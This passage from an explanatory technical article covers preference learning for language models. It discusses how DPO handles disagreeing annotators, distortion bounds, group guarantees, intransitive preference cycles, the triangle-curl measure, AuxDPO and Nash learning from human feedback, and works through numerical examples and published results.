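Comparing answers to different prompts doesn't help, because the two halves would still cancel out on every pair. Asking each person to pick the best of three answers does. Suppose the three are formal, neutral and casual, and that each step towards a person's preferred style is worth either 1 or 3 points to them:

| Population | Neutral beats formal in a pair | Formal is best of three | Neutral is best of three | Casual is best of three |
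|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about style | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Opposite halves, 1 point per step | 50% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Opposite halves, 3 points per step | 50% | 48% | 5% | 48% |

The neutral answer wins half of its pairs in all three populations, but it is rarely anyone's favourite when people have strong and opposite tastes. Asking each person to choose among all three answers reveals this, because a person who picks the formal answer prefers it to both the neutral and the casual one.

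Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that if enough people pick their favorite of three answers, their choices determine the whole distribution of preferences in the population. One choice per person is enough, and nobody has to rank all three answers. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that choices follow the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features vary enough. It also assumes that people's weights don't depend on which prompts and answers they see, and that extreme weights are rare enough.

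Learning the strength of people's preferences requires the assumption about noise. If people never made mistakes, their choices among three answers would show which styles they like but not how much. In the example with A and B, a third answer would therefore help only if people sometimes chose against their own preference.

The alternative is to collect many two-way choices from each person and record which labels came from the same person. The number of choices needed grows with the number of features, which could be thousands for a language model. But Shirali and colleagues show that just two labels from each person allow an approximate correction to DPO. If one person's labels agree with each other much better than different people's do, the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, not from noise.

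### Training a policy for each group

Chidambaram and colleagues also turn this idea into a training method called EM-DPO, after the statistical technique expectation-maximization. The developer chooses how many groups to use, and the method trains one policy per group by repeating two steps.

In one step, the method estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, based on how well that group's policy predicts the annotator's choices. Suppose two groups are equally large and an annotator has made three choices. If one group's policy gave each choice a probability of 0.8 and the other's gave each 0.4, the annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³), or 89 percent. After one choice, the probability would be 67 percent.

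In the other step, each policy is trained with the DPO loss on every annotator's choices, weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to that policy's group. When annotators choose among three answers, the loss uses the policy's predicted probability that the chosen answer is the best of the three. As in DPO, all three must answer the same prompt.

A developer who can't tell which group a user belongs to needs a single policy. The researchers minimize the largest regret of any group, meaning the amount by which its expected reward falls short of what its own best policy would achieve. They use regret instead of simply raising the lowest group's reward because annotators' choices don't determine the level of a group's rewards. Without that level, a developer can't tell which group's reward is lowest, but the level cancels in the regret. Comparisons across prompts wouldn't show which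 group's reward is lowest either, because people would still compare only their own rewards with one another.

The experiments used simulated people. In one, each person chose once from a set of phrases describing a personality, and two of the three personality types were exact opposites. The table shows how often the best policy for each type correctly predicted new choices.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2, opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
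|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped the opposite types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap with training on known types remained. A choice among three phrases also gives more information than a choice between two, so some of the gain might have appeared even without opposite types.

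In another experiment, simulated people from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with no difference above 3 points. Combining EM-DPO's policies into one had a clearer benefit. The largest regret for any country was 1.73 with the combined policy, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On the personality data, the corresponding figures were 3.44 and 4.14.

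### How much average welfare can be lost

The examples with A and B show that pooling can favour the wrong answer, but not how bad the result can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could provide by the average utility of the trained policy. The distortion of a training method is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

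They measure each person's utility for an answer from 0 to 1, and assume that the person prefers answer x to answer y with probability

σ( s · [ u(x) − u(y) ] )

where u is the person's utility and s describes how sharply choices respond to differences. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.) If people pick the worst possible answer over the best one in 100 times, s is about 4.6.

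No method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

if each person provides one comparison. D is close to 1 when s is small and close to s/2 when s is large. At an s of 4.6, it is 2.34.

The proof uses a population whose labels contain no information about which answer is better. Suppose 19 percent of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all other answers 0. The other 81 percent give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. When s is 4.6, the small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one balance, so every answer wins half of its comparisons. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.19, and the others have 0.08. A method that uses only these labels can find the special answer only by luck.

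Including answers to other prompts wouldn't help, because those comparisons could be coin tosses too. A second comparison from the same person might help, since anyone who picks the special answer once is likely to pick it again. But many standard voting rules, including the Borda count, have the same limit because they ignore which labels came from the same person.

The bounds for large s are:

| Method | No limit on drift from the reference model | With a limit on drift |
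|---|---|---|
| DPO and RLHF | Between about s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About s/2 | About s/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback skips fitting a reward and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. The policy it finds therefore wins at least half the time against the one with the highest average utility. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards the ends, and bounding it with straight lines shows that a policy can't win half of these comparisons if its average utility is more than D times lower. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the guarantee also holds with the usual KL penalty, as long as the comparison is with policies that stay at least as close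 to the reference model.

The exponential result for DPO requires a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model would write. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve answer C, which the reference model almost never writes. DPO then ranks A and B mainly by how often each beats C. If a tiny minority loves B, B may lose to C slightly less often than A does, even though A is much better on average. The policy can't move far enough from the reference model to write C, so it writes B instead of A. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion can be unlimited.

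Such a mismatch can occur in practice because developers often train on answers from other models, as Olmo 3's developers did. If the pairs come from the reference model itself, nobody knows whether DPO's distortion can grow exponentially. The bounds also describe the worst-case population rather than a typical one, and assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. The analysis treats each prompt separately and lets the policy represent any distribution over answers, so it leaves out how training on one prompt affects a network's answers to another.

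### Guarantees for groups

The average can be high even when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance. The developer must know which of these groups each person belongs to, both during training and when the model is in use, but still needs only one comparison per person.

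Nash learning could run separately on each group if the groups didn't overlap, but a 30-year-old nurse with children belongs to several groups and can receive only one policy. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train separately. The researchers' method, GLHF, keeps one distribution over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the distributions for their groups. Each comparison updates every group the annotator belongs to. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more data.

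With enough comparisons, each group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single distribution for that group. The distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone in the group has the same favourite answer and the policy is allowed to move far enough towards it. Grouping annotators is therefore useful when the members of each group want similar things. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee can't be better than D.

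Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into one comparison and measured utility from the ratings of people left out of training. The average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so learning one policy for everyone was worse for some groups than not learning at all. In a similar test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing different people, the figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers. Both tests involved choosing from a short fixed list, which is far easier than training a language model to write.

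### Whom to ask

Developers who use a language model to imitate people's choices face a related problem, because the model imitates some people more accurately than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies whose real labels to buy when the budget covers only some of the comparisons.

The method, WAPA, collects the label with the largest estimated benefit. It estimates the benefit by multiplying the expected error of the imitated label by a weight for the person and by a factor that favours people whose labels are still inaccurate. The developer can raise the weight for a priority group. In the main setting, the accuracy factor makes correcting the same error count about 2.5 times as much for someone whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy as for someone whose labels score 0.9.

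The researchers then used DPO to train policies on a mix of true and imitated labels. Policies trained on imitated labels alone predicted annotators' choices less well than policies trained on true labels alone, and collecting 20 percent of the true labels closed 75 to 86 percent of that gap. The annotators in these training runs were synthetic characters, so the result may not carry over to humans.

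The method needs a profile of each person and a record of whose preference each label describes. Comparing answers across prompts could replace neither.

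## Preferences that no single score can reproduce

When researchers pool the choices of people who disagree, DPO may learn a reward that serves many of them badly. A group, or one judge who weighs several criteria, can also make choices that don't fit any reward.

### Cycles and orders that do not fit

Suppose a judge compares three answers to a question about getting red wine out of a carpet. The judge ranks the answers on three criteria and, for each pair, picks the answer that ranks higher on more criteria.

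| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Answer A beats answer B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These preferences form a cycle, which no single score can reproduce.

Three criteria alone don't cause a cycle. If a judge adds up weighted scores, each answer gets one total, and totals can't form a cycle. The judge in the table instead counts how many criteria each answer wins and ignores how large the differences are. Tests by Pan and colleagues suggested that language models may do the same. The table could also describe three people who choose between each pair of answers by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

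Choices can also follow a consistent order and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 60 percent of the time. The log-odds of a win, meaning the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are 0.405 for each pair. Under the model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the log-odds of A beating C must be the sum, 0.811, which means A wins 69 percent of the time. If A beats C only 55 percent of the time, the log-odds are 0.201, which is 0.61 too low.

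The best-fitting rewards spread this error over all three pairs. They predict that A beats B and B beats C 55 percent of the time, and that A beats C 60 percent of the time. Each prediction is wrong by 5 percentage points, but the order is right. The fit is worse for a cycle in which each answer beats the next two thirds of the time. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, so they predict 50 percent for every pair.

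### The triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this gap into a general measure. If f(y₁, y₂) is the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ as an answer to some prompt, the curl of three answers is

curl(y₁, y₂, y₃) = f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)

In the example, the curl is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.201, or about 0.61. The triangle-curl, I, is the squared curl averaged over random prompts and three random answers to each.

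Wills and colleagues prove that I is zero exactly when one score per answer reproduces all the preferences. Given such scores, each log-odds is a difference between two of them, and the three differences sum to zero around the triangle. Conversely, if the curl is always zero, each answer can be scored by its log-odds against one fixed answer, and the difference between two scores is then the log-odds of one answer beating the other. DPO's implicit reward is also one number per answer, so its differences sum to zero around every triangle, whatever the policy.

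The theorems then bound DPO's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every true win probability. For the best policy that a given network can represent,

excess loss ≤ E/8 + I/24

excess loss ≥ δ² · I/6

E is the network's average squared error in reproducing the gaps between the best-fitting scores. The lower bound requires all true and predicted win probabilities to lie between δ and 1 − δ.

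A larger network can make E as small as the developer likes, but I depends only on people's preferences. Even a policy with a separate adjustable probability for every answer would have the same I, because it would still assign each answer one implicit reward.

Suppose each comparison draws two answers at random from A, B and C, sometimes drawing the same one twice. With win rates of 60, 60 and 55 percent, I is 0.083, and the smallest possible excess loss lies between the bounds of 0.0022 and 0.0034, close to the upper one. This is tiny compared with the loss of about 0.68 that even a perfect predictor would have because the choices are so noisy. For the cycle with win rates of two thirds, the excess is 0.038, about 11 times as large. No ranking can get all three pairs in that cycle right, so the best possible accuracy on pairs of different answers falls from 67 to 56 percent.

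The theorems exclude judges who never err, like the one in the wine example, because their log-odds would be infinite. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work. A dataset with only two answers per prompt contains no triangles. With three answers, a curl of 0.61 would reach twice its standard error only after about 130 independent votes on each pair.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

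DPO can also fail when one reward explains every choice. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so the triangle-curl is zero. But the policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and assigns the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

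If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to 1, because the first answer is 1 point better and β is 1. The first answer's probability rises from 33 to 67 percent, but the probability of the second answer, which is the best, falls to 9 percent. The average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first and second answers, θ falls to −0.5 and the average true reward rises to 2.2.

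More data of the same kind would not help, but a larger policy would, because it could raise the first answer's probability without lowering the second's as much. Gopalan and colleagues note that RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward even with this limited policy, because it maximizes reward directly instead of matching gaps.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each judged answer. A penalty keeps these numbers to values that would leave the best policy approximately unchanged, so they can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself,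 accuracy was 46.6 percent after DPO and 52.0 percent after AuxDPO.

AuxDPO can't help with cycles. The added numbers belong to single answers, so they cancel around a triangle just as rewards do.

### Datasets that fit one score by construction

Whether comparisons fit one score depends on how developers create them as well as on what people value. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate distributions and neither draw influences the other. The score of a response is then

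r(x, y) = log[ p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) ]

where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities of appearing as the chosen and as the rejected response. They also prove that any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from a process of this kind.

A single score can fit Olmo 3's reasoning pairs perfectly if its developers sampled the two responses in each pair independently. The score then measures how much more likely the large model was than the small one to write a response. This holds even if people's preferences contain cycles, because nobody's preferences went into the labels. The two responses may not be independent if a developer makes the chosen one by editing the rejected one.

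If no single score fits the preferences, training converges on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. Pukdee and colleagues checked this with simulated preferences among 16 items. With 128 comparisons, predicted win probabilities were wrong by 6.9 percentage points on average when a single score fit the preferences and by 10.2 when none did. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points, respectively.

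Pooling different people's choices can produce data that no single score fits. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide the resulting excess loss into a part caused by the model's internal features failing to distinguish some answers, and a part that remains because no score fits the preferences among the answers they do distinguish. They prove that richer features shrink the first part but raise a lower bound on the second, and extend the result to DPO. In experiments on data including joke ratings and sushi rankings, total loss was often lowest with features of intermediate detail.

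Richer features never raise a model's best possible loss, because the model doesn't have to use the extra detail. In the cycle with win rates of two thirds, the best prediction is 50 percent for every pair, whether the features distinguish all three answers or can't tell A from C. The excess loss is also the same, but it falls entirely in the second part if the features distinguish all three answers and entirely in the first if they can't tell A from C. When total loss does rise with richer features, the cause must lie in how training fits the reward.

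### How common cycles are

A count of cycles means little unless we know how many would occur by chance. A judge who compares three answers in pairs and decides each comparison by coin toss produces a cycle 25 percent of the time. A judge who has one consistent order but gets each comparison wrong independently with probability e produces a cycle with probability e · (1 − e). The cycle occurs when the judge gets only the comparison between the best and worst answers wrong, or gets only the other two wrong.

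*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that 96 percent of triples without ties were free of cycles in the combined judgements of several crowd workers, with a range of 91 to 100 percent across queries. For language models that judge long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates between 4.7 and 15.3 percent. The last column shows the error rate at which a judge with a single consistent ranking would produce as many cycles.

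| Judge | Cycles | Error rate that would explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, combined | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | 19% |

These error rates are all plausible, so the cycles could all be noise. An error rate of one in six, which would roughly match the annotators' agreement on Reddit summaries, produces cycles in 14 percent of triples.

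*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) finds cycles in most of seven datasets on subjects such as food, jokes, films, an election and a video game. In five of them, more than half the items belong to at least one cycle. But in a set of 50 items, each item belongs to 1,176 triples, so nearly every item could be part of a cycle even if few triples were cycles.

Repeated comparisons can separate noise from a lasting pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies a rule that any single score must satisfy, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the noise is alike for all answers. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate over C must be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. Win rates of 60 percent for A over B, 60 percent for B over C and 55 percent for A over C break this rule by 5 points. With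 the wording and order of the options fixed, seven language models broke it by more than sampling noise could explain. The excess averaged between 0.02 and 9.2 points, depending on the model and task. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The paper attributes this to several consistent orderings within a language model, learned from people with different values. But patchy knowledge can look much like a mixture of values, since the same pattern appeared on factual questions, which have one correct order. When asked which of two cities had more inhabitants, OLMo 3 7B exceeded the noise level by 6.3 points. Describing OLMo's answers about cities with the statistical model took the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, compared with only 2.4 for its answers to moral dilemmas.

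### Correcting cycles or modelling them

Some developers treat cycles as mistakes. The procedure behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, corrects labels or gives them less weight if they contradict a reward model checked against human-verified data. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labelling, but if they come from real conflicts between criteria, the procedure removes evidence of those conflicts.

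Others give each answer more than one number. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents an answer as a list of numbers. With two numbers each, the log-odds that answer a beats answer b are

a₁ · b₂ − a₂ · b₁

Three answers spaced evenly around a circle centred on zero then form a cycle, with each beating the next by the same margin.

Two numbers per answer aren't enough to represent a cycle of three answers and a fourth that beats them all. If the three are evenly spaced, the fourth answer's log-odds against them add up to zero wherever it lies, so it can't be ahead of all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this case. The model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle, while a model with separate parts for an overall order and for cycles learned both.

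Both papers made their cycles from UltraFeedback's separate scores by comparing each pair of answers on a different criterion. For example, A and B might be compared on honesty, and B and C on helpfulness. The experiments therefore show that these models can learn cycles, but not that people's overall choices contain them.

### Nash learning

Every answer in a cycle loses to another, so a model that predicts cycles doesn't settle what a policy should write. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose a goal that doesn't need a best answer. They train a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. For the cycle with win rates of two thirds, the equilibrium policy writes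 each answer a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always wrote C.

An equilibrium policy differs most clearly from one that maximizes a single reward when groups are nearly equal. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer B to A, 35 percent prefer A to C, 35 percent prefer C to B, and everyone is indifferent about the other pairs. A gets a slightly higher reward than B or C, so a policy that maximizes reward without a penalty always writes A. The equilibrium policy writes A and B 35 percent of the time each, and C 30 percent. A penalty narrows the difference. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three equally often, DPO would write A 45 percent of the time, C 32 percent and B 23 percent.

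To reach the equilibrium, the policy and an opponent each write an answer at every training step. The policy's reward is the preference model's estimated probability that its answer wins, minus the usual penalty for drift. If the opponent is the current policy, training can circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues therefore use a blend of the current policy and the reference model as the opponent. They prove that, for policies that can represent any distribution, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents another way to stabilise training and studies it for policies with shared parameters, which are closer to real networks.

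Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The model trained with the best of six blends beat RLHF 59.8 percent of the time, and the one trained with the worst won 28.4 percent. Training against the current policy alone gave a win rate of 48.9 percent. The researchers say the experiment doesn't show either method to be superior, because Nash learning and RLHF relied on different learned models of people's preferences and the settings weren't thoroughly tuned. The best version also beat all 13 other models in the comparison, so there was a clear winner among whole models and no need to mix them.

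Nash learning takes more computation than DPO because it generates new text throughout training. Choosing among answers is also slower without scores, since comparing every pair of 64 answers takes 2,016 judgements, while ranking them by score takes 64 scores.

Nash learning also counts narrow and large wins alike, so its goal can differ from maximizing reward even when a single score fits the preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose rewards are 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a policy that must write the worst answer twice as often as the best. If the policy writes only those two, its average reward is 0.73, compared with 0.69 if it always writes the middle answer. But the middle answer wins 50.5 percent of comparisons against the mixture of the other two, so Nash learning would choose it. Nash learning still has the better worst-case guarantee for average welfare,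 as the bounds on distortion showed.

### Triangles across prompts

Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl for three answers to one prompt, but the same sum can be computed for answers to three different prompts. Judges could compare a reply about a scratching dog with one about chili, the chili reply with one about a tax form, and the tax reply with the dog reply.

This would be a better test for several dimensions than the reversals in the JPO study, because differences between prompts can't cause a curl. Each prompt's offset is added once and subtracted once in the sum, so it cancels.

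All three answers should come from different prompts. If two share a prompt, even preferences that follow a single scale can produce a curl, because people find it harder to compare answers across prompts. Suppose the dog's owner got two replies, the first 1 point better than the second and the second 1 point better than the chili reply. If log-odds equal the reward gap within a prompt but only 70 percent of the gap across prompts, the curl is 1 + 0.7 − 1.4 = 0.3.

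A curl in pooled votes could also come from people who each use a different scale, as in Condorcet's paradox. To rule this out, the same people would have to judge all three pairs, preferably more than once. The JPO study did not collect such judgements.

Even if the test found lasting cycles, JPO could not learn them. It gives each combination of prompt and answer one implicit reward, so its reward gaps sum to zero around a triangle of three prompts, just as DPO's do among three answers to one prompt.
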